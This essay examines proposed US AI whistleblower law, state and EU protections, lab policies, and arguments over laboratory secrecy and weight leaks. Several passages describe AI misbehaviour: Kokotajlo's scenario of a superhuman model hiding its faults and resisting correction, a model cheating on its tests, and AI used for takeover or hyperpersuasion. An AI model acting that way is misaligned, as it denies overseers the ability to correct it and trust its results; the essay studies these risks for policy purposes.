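An employee could report an AI-related violation of federal law. Gitau and colleagues object that this omits violations of state law, a notable gap while most rules written for frontier models come from the states.

She could also report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. In either case she would need only a reasonable belief, so she would still be protected if she made an honest and sensible mistake. But the danger alone is not enough, so someone who reported a problem on the day she discovered it might have to explain why she thought the company was already failing to deal with it.

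The bill separately protects reports of any security lapse that "could potentially allow" somebody to acquire advanced AI technology by theft or other means. The technology must be at or beyond the state of the art, but the employee doesn't have to show that anyone broke the law or that the technology is dangerous. Under the bill, a company could not lawfully punish an engineer for telling the FBI that half its employees can copy the weights of its newest model.

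People who want tighter control of weights should therefore support the bill's protections for employees who disclose risks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that the company had reprimanded him for sending its board a memo about weak security against foreign theft. OpenAI later dismissed him over an alleged leak and denied that his security concerns were the reason. Whatever the reason, an employee who reads about the dispute may hesitate to report a security flaw.

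The bill would protect an employee who reports a risk to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect reports within the company to the employee's supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate or act. It would not cover disclosures to journalists, campaign groups or the public. Bullock and Arnold call this limit sensible, because a law without it might let a disgruntled employee hand technical secrets to a competitor.

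The bill protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure. The 2016 immunity does not cover a report that reveals a trade secret to warn of a danger that breaks no law, so a company might argue that such a disclosure was unlawful and that the bill did not protect it either. A court might well reject that argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose. Congress could avoid the dispute by extending the immunity to every report that the bill protects.

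**Remedies.** A person who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department did not reach a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* supports this option to sue because agency complaints often take a long time.

An employee who won her case would get her job back with the same seniority, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs. A researcher earning $400,000 a year who was out of work for 18 months would receive $1.2 million in back pay before interest. The bill does not mention lost equity, which at these companies can be worth more than salary. A court could presumably award it as compensation or under a clause that allows "any other appropriate remedy".

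The bill uses the same burden of proof as a law that protects airline workers. The employee must show that her report contributed to the decision to punish her. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.

Which side has the burden of proof could decide cases like one that Sayidali and colleagues describe. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denied the discrimination. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and when the evidence is that uncertain, the side with the burden of proof will often lose.

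The bill's deadlines need attention because it seems to adopt the airline law's procedure, including its 90-day limit for workers to complain to the Labor Department. If so, the six years the bill allows for a lawsuit would be of little use to a worker who missed the 90-day deadline.

Under the bill, no contract, company policy or condition of employment could remove these rights. An employer also could not require an employee to go to arbitration, a private alternative to court, before seeking relief. Had the bill been law, OpenAI could not have used its exit agreements to stop former employees from reporting a danger to Congress. But the bill would not have freed Kokotajlo to criticise the company in a newspaper, because it gives no one that right.

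### What happened to the bill

Twenty-two groups urged the chairman of the responsible Senate committee to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* reports that a companion bill went to the House Education and Workforce Committee. In mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold thought the proposal was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen.

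In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. But on 14 July the Senate voted not to begin debating the bill, for reasons unrelated to whistleblowers. Democrats had objected to its funding level and to military action involving Iran, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

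Grassley next tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent in late September, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). This procedure is quick, but a single senator can stop it by objecting. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes objections to several other bills that week. Grassley's bill did not pass and was still pending on 5 November.

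Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress in the elections of 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Senate at 56 to 44. If the current Congress does not pass the protections, alone or in the defence bill, before it ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The change of majority may matter less for this bill than for most, since half its original Senate sponsors are Democrats.

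Congress could also protect whistleblowers through a broader AI law. The Obernolte-Trahan draft of June 2026 included its own whistleblower protections, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. The draft's safety rules later became the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office told Saxena that the act would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

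Congress could override a state's protection for employees without providing an equally good federal one. The coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. opposed federal preemption partly because of this risk. Trahan has since been reworking the bill so that it would displace only weaker state laws, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise.

### State and European protections

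California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, already protects some laboratory employees. Illinois and New York rely on whistleblower laws that cover every industry. The European Union's general whistleblower directive of 2019, which member states carry out through their own laws, has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

| Law | Persons | Subject matter | Recipients | Remedies |
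|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose work includes assessing or managing critical safety risks | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues able to investigate | Court orders against retaliation; legal fees |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Employees in any industry | Violations of state or federal law; substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | Public bodies, courts, supervisors, company officers and directors | Reinstatement, back pay, damages, legal fees, civil penalties |
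| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Current and former employees; individual contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies, usually after an attempt to tell the employer | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees; punitive damages for malicious retaliation |
| European Union, Directive 2019/1937 | Workers, contractors, managers, shareholders, trainees, applicants and former staff | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | Employer and public authorities; the public in limited cases | Compensation and interim relief under national law; the employer must justify its action |

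SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The law does not protect a chip engineer who overhears colleagues discussing a failed test, because assessing safety is not her job. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* prefers the federal bill because it covers more people and more kinds of disclosure while protecting employers' legitimate interests.

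SB 53 protects more disclosures than its 50-death threshold suggests, because a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework violates the law. A safety employee can report that violation without predicting 50 deaths, but her protection then depends partly on what her employer chose to promise. Bullock and Arnold warned California's policy group against making protection depend on company policies, because that would discourage companies from adopting strong ones. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring frameworks to cover specified subjects, but a company can still write its framework vaguely.

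Illinois and New York don't require a violation of law or a disaster on that scale. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the only state that protects more than reports of illegal acts, but Bullock and Arnold cite an Illinois statute with almost the same standard. These laws would help a researcher in Chicago or Manhattan, but most of the leading American laboratories have their headquarters in or near San Francisco.

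The European directive has no separate protection for people who report dangers that break no law. Such protection is less necessary there because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a provider that ignored a serious danger would often be breaking the law. If Congress passed comparable safety duties, the federal bill's danger clause would matter less in the United States for the same reason.

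European law also comes closest to the fourth request in the "Right to Warn" letter. An employee may go public if she has reported to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action, normally within three months. She may go public immediately if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent danger, or that a report to the authorities would expose her to retaliation or have little chance of success. If she meets the conditions, her disclosure is lawful even when it contains trade secrets. An engineer in San Francisco could send a report to the European Commission's AI Office, but American law would normally govern any dismissal that followed.

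### What the laboratories promise

OpenAI published a "Raising Concerns Policy" in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy forbids retaliation, provides a hotline that staff can use anonymously and recognises their right to report to government agencies. In its safety policy of the same month, Anthropic promised staff a way to report breaches anonymously to the official in charge of the policy. It also promised not to use agreements that would discourage former employees from raising safety concerns in public, and not to prevent them from revealing that such agreements existed. Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation against people who report possible misconduct, though Google did not write it specifically for AI risks.

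Anthropic's promise on public criticism goes further than the federal bill, which protects only reports to officials and within the company. The promise also meets part of the first request in the "Right to Warn" letter. None of these policies gives staff a general right to publish confidential information when other reporting channels fail.

The main weakness of such policies is that the company controls them. It can revise them, and its own managers normally decide whether it has complied. An employee might persuade a court that a written promise was binding, but suing would be a slow and uncertain way to recover a job. California has made one common promise a legal duty. SB 53 requires large developers to let safety employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, give the employee monthly updates on the company's response, and inform their directors every quarter.

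### Bad-faith claims

Employers worry that a worker who expects to be fired for poor performance will file a safety report first, so that the dismissal looks like retaliation. The federal bill would give him some leverage, because the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. The company might therefore pay him to settle a weak claim.

Employees would still have to show that they reasonably believed what they reported, which should defeat claims about invented dangers. A company that had recorded an employee's poor work before the report would also have a good defence to a retaliation claim. The airline law lets the Labor Department order a person who complains in bad faith to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees. That would do little to deter a well-paid researcher, but Congress could raise the figure. The European directive also requires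 states to penalise people who knowingly report false information.

The Labor Department already handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal laws, and most of these complaints are dismissed or withdrawn. This could mean that many complaints are weak, or that many real victims cannot prove their case. Either way, it suggests that employees cannot easily keep a job just by filing a complaint.

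Bullock and Arnold argue that the bill would burden companies very little, because they need only refrain from retaliation. That somewhat understates the cost, since even an employer that hasn't retaliated has to keep careful records and defend itself. But these are ordinary expenses for a company with a legal department, and banks and airlines have paid them for decades. They would be harder for a small business that uses AI to afford, which is a reason for Congress to narrow the bill's definition of AI.

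A more serious form of bad faith would be to use a safety report as cover for taking secrets. The bill does not protect an engineer who sends training code to a rival, but she could still send officials far more than they need. An agency can lose documents as easily as a company can, so Bullock and Arnold proposed that California set up a secure office or hotline for AI disclosures, with procedures for handling sensitive material. A separate objection, that employees' disclosures would damage trust inside laboratories, applies to honest reports too.

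### Whether "danger" is too vague

One objection to legally protecting reports of danger is that nobody will know in advance which reports qualify. A company can check whether it broke a law, but reasonable people disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous.

Congress has used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" in its protections for federal employees since 1978, and judges have partly defined it. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the head of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* that she had too few officers to patrol parks and parkways safely. The government dismissed her the following year. The appeals court in her case said judges should consider how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. In 2011 the board that hears federal employees' appeals ordered the government to reinstate her.

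Her case supports both sides of the argument. The board could apply the standard to a prediction without requiring that anyone had died. But she waited more than six years for the result. She had also spoken to a newspaper, which federal employees are often allowed to do but which the AI bill would not protect.

Suppose a test shows that a model gives practical help with making a dangerous virus, and the company plans to release it next month without new safeguards. An employee who reported this would have a strong claim to protection, because the harm is serious and could come soon, and the test is evidence that it is likely. A researcher who believes that models built ten years from now may escape human control would have a much weaker claim. The possible harm is greater, but experts disagree about how likely it is and when it might come. Bullock and Arnold think the bill probably won't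 protect reports about highly speculative future harms.

Many of the "Right to Warn" signatories worried about that kind of harm, so the standard is more likely to exclude sincere people with long-term fears than to protect people with frivolous complaints. Bullock made a similar point about the whole bill in *A Right to Warn*, a Lawfare podcast interview, saying that "at most" it "doesn't go far enough".

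The uncertainty is hardest on the employee, who has to guess how a court will see her report before she makes it. Congress could keep the standard and reduce the guesswork by listing examples that always qualify, such as a failed test for dangerous abilities or an incident that the company concealed. Federal law already protects railway workers who report a "hazardous safety or security condition" in good faith, and that wording is no more precise.

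## Whether AI laboratories should be able to keep secrets

Whistleblower laws let employees warn officials but leave most of a laboratory's secrets intact. Some critics think this secrecy is dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, wants laboratories to tell the public far more about their most capable models while keeping the weights secret. Samuel Shadrach, who writes about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, would accept even the weights becoming public if the companies' aims and decisions did too. Defenders of confidentiality reply that safety work depends on it and that openness would help competitors and criminals. The strength of these arguments depends largely on how much the laboratories are hiding.

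### What insiders know

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company*, by Buck and Anders, in 2026. In it, Buck guesses that the private information he would get from a job at a frontier laboratory would be as useful to him, for making AI go well, as a crystal ball that could see 2.5 months ahead. The laboratory employees he asked informally gave similar answers.

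Buck is unusually well informed because he talks to laboratory staff all the time, and some researchers occasionally tell him things that sound like leaks of proprietary information. A legislator knows much less, so inside access would advance her knowledge by more months than it would his.

The most important information Buck lacks is how companies train their models to behave safely. For example, very little is public about character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Some employees he knows changed their view of the danger moderately after learning such details, while others said the details made little difference. He ranks early knowledge of what new models can do second. He ranks algorithms last, because most of what researchers know about misalignment (an AI pursuing goals that its developers did not intend) doesn't depend on them.

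The delay before the public learns of a new model varies a lot. OpenAI finished the main stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months. Buck and Anders think competition now pushes companies to release models sooner. Even so, Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*.

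Buck and Anders expect the gap to widen if AI starts to speed up a company's own research and the company pulls ahead of its rivals. The company would then face less pressure to release its best model. Progress would also be faster than it is now, so the public might learn of a decision too late to change it.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secret development

*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo thinks there is a good chance that somebody will train AGI before 2030, and he worries that they will do so in secret.

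He expects the company that does so to hide it. In April 2025 he guessed that the public typically heard of a new ability three to nine months after it first existed, and he predicts that the leaders of an AGI project will try to keep their secret for longer. They would fear a public backlash, faster competition and a government order to stop. Secrecy would also be easier than it is now, because AI would do much of the research and fewer employees would need to know.

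A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which worries to act on. Kokotajlo expects the company to bring in the White House early. A president who first learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already supported it would regard the whistleblower as a traitor. That president would also hesitate to consult many outside experts, because each of them might leak.

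Kokotajlo thinks this group would probably miss something. Developers can notice and correct many faults in an AI, but some faults might lead the system to hide them or resist correction. Once the AI is more capable than its overseers and has wide access to their computers, one such fault could be catastrophic. He thinks secret development would most likely produce a misaligned superhuman AI that the people in charge believe is safe. They would have a strong motive to believe it, since otherwise they would have to admit to taking an enormous risk.

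If the AI did work as intended, the same few people would have unprecedented power. They could instruct it to help them take over the government. Kokotajlo also describes a more ordinary temptation, in which executives ask the AI how to avoid standing trial for reckless decisions they made early on.

He used to think openness would make matters worse by intensifying the race between developers. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will learn the secrets by spying. He points out that the Soviet Union found out about the atomic bomb even though the Manhattan Project hid it from Congress.

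The argument for openness is stronger for catching missed faults than for preventing a seizure of power. More reviewers are more likely to find a fault, but knowing a company's plans doesn't give the public a way to stop them. Kokotajlo concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions. One commenter on his post went further and argued that whoever chooses the AI's goals will hold all the power, because no existing institution can turn humanity's wishes into instructions for it. Openness might still make a coup harder, since courts, legislators and employees can't resist a plan they don't know about.

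### Openness without the weights

Kokotajlo is less sure of his remedies than of his diagnosis, but he suggests several:

- Chief executives would state publicly that training AGI in secret is unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it.
- Once a company's models reached certain benchmark scores, it would publish the best results of its internal models.
- At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company used internally.
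- The company would publish a safety case, meaning a reasoned argument that its models do not endanger the public. Employees could criticise it online without asking permission.

The wider purpose is to make regulation possible. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later advised the White House, have argued that nobody can regulate AI deliberately if the public and many experts don't know what companies are building.

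None of these measures requires a company to hand over its weights. Outside researchers could test a model through the company's own servers. Kokotajlo says he wants a compromise in which "terrorists don't have access to the weights". His argument therefore does not support an engineer who uploads a frontier model in protest, even if she shares his fears about secrecy.

According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo now directs the AI Futures Project, which in 2026 published AI 2040, a plan for delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* goes well beyond his earlier requests. Under a US-China agreement to limit the pace of AI development, companies would publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments. Anyone could pay to run experiments on unfinished models inside guarded data centres. The weights would stay there, and even the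 companies' own researchers could not view them.

The project warns that leaked weights would greatly speed up covert AI programmes and increase misuse, though it considers neither necessarily fatal. One of its defences is to limit the data leaving a research site to about one megabyte per second. At that speed, copying a model with a trillion two-byte weights would take about 23 days. A thief would also have to outbid everyone else for the connection, and a public log would record everything that left. The limit would protect small models much less, since a file the size of the largest LLaMA would take only a day and a half.

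Algorithms would be much harder to contain, because a researcher can memorise an idea. The project guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under its plan. It guesses 47% if researchers worked inside a secure site and only redacted reports came out, and 14% if the researchers could not leave or communicate with anyone outside. It calls these guesses very rough and says its members are not security experts.

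The project accepts the extra leakage because it fears bad regulation more than covert programmes. It also concedes that companies might avoid research that could embarrass them, since they could no longer hide the results. The scheme depends on the agreement with China, which would slow the discovery of new algorithms and so leave less to leak. An employee who published her laboratory's training code today would help competitors who have not agreed to slow down.

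### Trust between colleagues

Joshua Achiam, then a research scientist at OpenAI, gave the best-known defence of confidentiality in June 2024, in response to the "Right to Warn" letter. The letter asked companies not to punish staff who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. Achiam said this would let safety staff disclose whatever they saw fit. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he would have supported a narrower request to let staff discuss risks without revealing confidential material.

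Achiam's main concern was how safety staff work with other employees. According to TIME, he wrote that those employees have to know "we will keep their confidences", and he called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". An engineer who finds that her model has been cheating on its tests, for example, is less likely to ask the safety team to investigate if she thinks her messages may end up in a newspaper. She may fix the problem quietly instead, and the safety team would lose the chance to study it.

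Aviation offers some support for this view. American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to a NASA programme since 1976, and the regulator generally doesn't punish them for unintentional violations they report. But NASA removes the names and publishes the reports. This protects the pilot's identity without keeping the hazard secret, and a laboratory could do the same with many of its test results.

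TIME noted that the trust argument depends partly on the company's leaders behaving responsibly. William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher who signed the letter, told the magazine that Sam Altman, the chief executive, felt the need to sit on every body that might oversee him. An outside law firm had investigated Altman's conduct and found no need to remove him, and OpenAI's new board said it had full confidence in him. An employee who distrusts that board still has nowhere inside the company to report concerns.

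Achiam also said that laboratories had always let their staff voice worries about AI risk in public, as long as they did not share confidential information. Mowshowitz doubted that this was the only limit, but he too thought the letter's request to protect confidential disclosures was "asking a lot".

Achiam later used that freedom himself. In October 2025 Encode, a small nonprofit that had worked on California's AI safety law, accused OpenAI of using its court battle with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. Achiam, by then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). He revealed nothing confidential, which shows that an employee can criticise a company without leaking. But he also wrote that he was possibly risking his whole career, so he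 cannot have felt very secure in speaking out.

The trust argument is strongest against publishing what colleagues said in private, and weaker against publishing the result of a dangerous-capability test, because nobody shared that result in confidence.

### Help for competitors

A disclosure can also speed up a laboratory's competitors. Kokotajlo answers that spies will find out anyway, but this mostly concerns China. A commenter on his post pointed out that American companies probably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Internal test scores and candid employees would help rivals attract investors and show them which lines of research work. Wider access to the models would also make distillation easier.

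OpenAI's o1 shows how valuable a hint about a training method can be to competitors. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, to train o1 to write out its reasoning before answering. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the approach. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable open-weight model, R1, only four months later. If an employee had described the method in late 2023, competitors might have started work on it most of a year earlier.

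News of a failed safety test would help them much less. If Buck is right that algorithms matter least for understanding the risk, an employee can usually leave them out of a warning. Training methods are harder to leave out. Buck particularly wants to know how companies combine safety training with the reinforcement learning that makes models more capable, but that information would also interest a rival laboratory.

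It is also unclear how much harm speeding up competitors would do. A long lead improves safety only if the leading company uses the time to be careful, and Kokotajlo expects it to build something more powerful instead. But bringing more companies up to the frontier would make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate.

### Dangerous information

Some facts about risk are useful to attackers. An employee who reveals the exact prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison warns the public but also helps poisoners. Computer security researchers usually tell the software's maker about a flaw first and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. This gives the maker time to fix the flaw but doesn't let it ignore the problem indefinitely. A laboratory could treat a jailbreak of a closed model the same way.

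Secrecy has sometimes denied an enemy an advantage. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists relied on a mistaken measurement of their own and chose heavy water, which was far scarcer. Even a general warning can do harm. Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote in 1999 that his group became aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about them.

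These cases justify withholding particular facts for a time, but not hiding that a model failed a test, since an attacker would learn little from that about how to exploit the failure. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* similarly calls for more transparency about unreleased models while accepting that openness sometimes conflicts with security.

### How leaks can reduce the number of witnesses

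Managers who fear leaks can share information with fewer people. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, says it wrote an internal secrecy policy to avoid worsening the race between developers. It reasoned that secrets are harder to keep when there are more of them or they must be kept longer, so it restricted information by project and accepted that this would keep some things secret unnecessarily.

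One leak could deprive the public of several later warnings if the company responds by letting fewer employees see the results of dangerous-capability tests. Suppose 200 employees see these results, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting a serious problem. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If the company then shows the results to only 20 people, the chance falls to about 18%. These figures are invented, and restricting access might also make the remaining staff more or less willing to speak.

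Nobody seems to have measured how laboratories respond to leaks. Kokotajlo expects them to restrict information even without leaks as they improve their security, and AI systems may replace many of the employees who would have seen the results. Employees could therefore lose access even if they never leaked anything. A legal duty to publish test results would be more reliable than either leaks or employee loyalty, because it would apply however few employees knew the results. Somebody would still have to check that the company was telling the truth.

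### Sharing secrets with selected outsiders

Laboratories could also share their secrets with a limited number of outsiders. California already requires large developers to report every three months to the state's Office of Emergency Services on the risks of models they use internally. The law exempts those reports from public records requests, so competitors and voters don't see them.

Outside evaluators can learn more, but confidentiality makes their work harder too. *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), an essay by an employee of the model-testing nonprofit METR, describes METR's review of the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to connect every question to that risk in advance, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff vetted the answers, and the companies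 could redact whatever they had shared.

For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss the material. When more people saw it, they raised many points the first group had missed. In a related exercise, one employee worked alone for three weeks and had to hide his progress from his own manager. A friend of the essay's author compared the review to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

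This is some of the best evidence for Kokotajlo's claim that small groups overlook things, although it comes from an evaluator with an interest in wider access. The essay still treats total transparency as unlikely, because companies would lose very valuable intellectual property and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. It predicts a more limited system built on outside auditors.

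*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* (2026) suggests having competitors review a laboratory's models. Once a laboratory began using a model internally, it would have to give researchers at rival laboratories, and possibly evaluators such as METR, access to it, but would keep the weights. Rivals have the skill to find faults and a motive to report them. They could also use the model in their own research, so a laboratory would gain less from building AI that speeds up AI research.

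The proposal concedes that it would probably speed up progress at first by helping companies that have fallen behind. Laboratories would also resist it. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI staff were using Anthropic's programming tool shortly before the launch of GPT-5.

Auditors who work inside a laboratory seem more practical. They could see confidential material without revealing it to competitors, and employees' private remarks could stay within the company. But a company that can redact everything can also silence its auditor, so the arrangement works only if the auditor is free to report a serious danger to the government.

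### Shadrach's world without secrets

Shadrach doubts that carefully limited disclosure is enough. In May 2025, he imagined a world in which even the most powerful organisations could not keep secrets. People could compare an organisation's real aims with their own and, if they disliked those aims, join together to shut it down or build a replacement. He considers this more directly democratic than the control people have now.

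In such a world, dangerous technology would also become public, including weapons designs and the weights of advanced AI. Shadrach accepts this only as a by-product of the organisations' values and decisions becoming public. He also thinks technical knowledge matters less than people suppose. Only nine governments have nuclear weapons, and he guesses that threats from those nine deter the others more than a lack of technical knowledge does. He thinks most biological weapons still require industrial production, which governments can monitor.

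His first choice is a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, and he hopes leaked information about AI companies would help bring one about. He doubts that a short period of secret development would help solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and thinks such a period is neither necessary nor sufficient for solving it. He expects a leak or a rival to end any such period within five years. If somebody builds superintelligence anyway and humanity survives, he would want many organisations to have it, because a small group in sole control could establish a lasting dictatorship.

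A five-year lead is a generous assumption, given that open-weight models trail closed ones by months. But a laboratory can use a lead to find and repair particular faults even if it doesn't solve alignment. Shadrach also understates the value of know-how in building nuclear weapons. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, used them in Pakistan's weapons programme and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 under foreign pressure, which fits Shadrach's account, but Pakistan and North Korea built bombs.

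His two wishes for AI also conflict. A halt would be easier to enforce if nobody outside a few guarded sites had a powerful model to build on. If the weights were public, a covert programme could begin with a finished model and try to improve it.

Even on its own terms, Shadrach's argument doesn't justify leaking weights alone. A weights file contains no record of what the executives wanted or how they reached their decisions. Someone who leaked only the weights would release the dangerous technology without the information that, for Shadrach, makes the danger acceptable.

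### Whether the public could stop a small group

Shadrach recognises that a small group might one day be able to make biological weapons. He would prefer the world to stop the research before then. If it didn't, he would still weakly prefer openness. This preference depends on the weakest step in his argument, the assumption that a majority could shut down any small group once it had plenty of public information about that group.

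Many small groups might still be able to keep secrets even if powerful organisations couldn't. The public would first have to find such a group. A large company has thousands of employees, suppliers and investors, any of whom might reveal something, while five people in a rented building may have no employees, suppliers or investors.

Finding the group does not always prevent an attack either. On 1 January 1995 a leading Japanese newspaper reported that investigators had found traces linked to the nerve agent sarin near a compound belonging to the religious sect Aum Shinrikyo. The Japanese state was far stronger than the sect and had good reason to suspect it, but the police were still preparing a large raid when the sect released sarin on the Tokyo subway that March, killing at least 13 people.

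Giving everyone the same tools doesn't solve this problem, because the tools may help attackers more than defenders. An attacker needs only one opening and can choose when to attack, while defenders have to protect everyone all the time. The threats that keep governments from building nuclear weapons also work less well on a group with no territory to defend, especially if its members are willing to die.

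Shadrach himself may have a reason to doubt the majority's power. A short post on the page for *Has anyone on lesswrong thought about starting a SecureDrop server*, apparently also his, gives its author's strongest argument against superintelligence that obeys its creators. A small group might use it to take over the world through "hyperpersuasion", the ability to talk people into almost anything. If someone can persuade the majority of anything, the majority can't be relied on to shut that person down. He could reply that rival AI systems would expose the manipulation, but the rivals would have to be about equally good, and people would have to listen to them in time.

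The assumption would be more plausible if nobody could keep secrets. *The Transparent Society* defends roughly that idea, arguing that universal openness would curb the misuse of dangerous technology and that surveillance might be less tyrannical if everyone could see the data. This would mean watching private citizens as closely as companies. Shadrach's argument starts with leaks from powerful organisations, which are a much smaller change and would not reveal what a few people were doing in a rented building.

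His assumption works best for training new frontier models, which takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide and that a government can switch off. Running a finished model takes far less computing power, so if the weights leaked, the public would have to watch thousands of small teams as well as a handful of laboratories.

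## Whether a warning can be given without the weights

Kokotajlo wants the public to know what laboratories are building but not to get the weights. That works only if outsiders can check a warning about a model they cannot download.

An employee can support a warning with a statement, a document, a description of a test that somebody else can repeat, or the model's weights. A statement rests on her word, but if it names the test, the date and the version of the model, an official knows which records to demand. A document shows what the company wrote down at the time. If somebody else repeats the test, nobody has to trust her or the company, but the tester needs a way to query the model. With the weights, an examiner can also study the model's internal calculations and retrain it.

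The amount of evidence a warning needs depends on who receives it. A state attorney general can demand records and question managers, so a detailed statement may be enough to start an investigation. A journalist has no such powers and will usually want a document or a second source.

### A withheld test result

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco tests whether a new model gives useful help with 20 tasks involved in making a biological weapon. Her company's published safety framework sets the limit at 5 tasks, and the model helps with 14. The framework also promises that the company will include such results in its quarterly risk report to California's Office of Emergency Services. The company leaves this one out and starts using the model internally. (This case is fictional. Unlike the company that Bullock and Arnold imagine, this one has clearly violated California law, by breaking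 its own framework.)

She is making two claims, that the model exceeded the limit and that the company hid the result.

| What she does | Proof | Possible harm | Reversibility | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a summary to the attorney general | Her word, with enough detail to find the records | Very little | High: he can drop a mistaken complaint | Strong |
| Sends him the test report | The recorded result and who received it | Small, unless his office loses a report containing dangerous details | Fair: few people hold copies | Strong for relevant pages, weaker for unrelated files |
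| Gives the report to a journalist | The same document, open to public challenge | Larger, if the journalist prints dangerous details | Low: the company can reply but readers already know | Little in the United States |
| Publishes the weights | The model's abilities, but not the concealment | Possibly severe | None | Practically none |

The summary may fail if the company denies that the test took place or has deleted the results. A few pages of the report are enough to guard against both if they give the score, the date, the model's version and the names of the managers who received the report. She can leave out the tasks and the model's answers, the parts that someone building a weapon would want.

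If the attorney general does nothing, an employee has more reason to go to a journalist, since publicity may push him or the legislature to act. But she would lose most of her legal protection by doing so.

Publishing the weights is a poor way even to prove the employee's claim. Outsiders who test the model might confirm that it helps with biological weapons, but not that the company hid the result. They would probably use different questions from the company's, so the company could dispute the comparison. If her warning is correct, publishing the weights also gives everyone the ability she was warning about.

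### Telling an outside evaluator

She might prefer to tell an independent expert who can judge the test, such as someone at METR, but she could lose her job for it. In October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company suspected them of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The three said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

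Korbak said he was told he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

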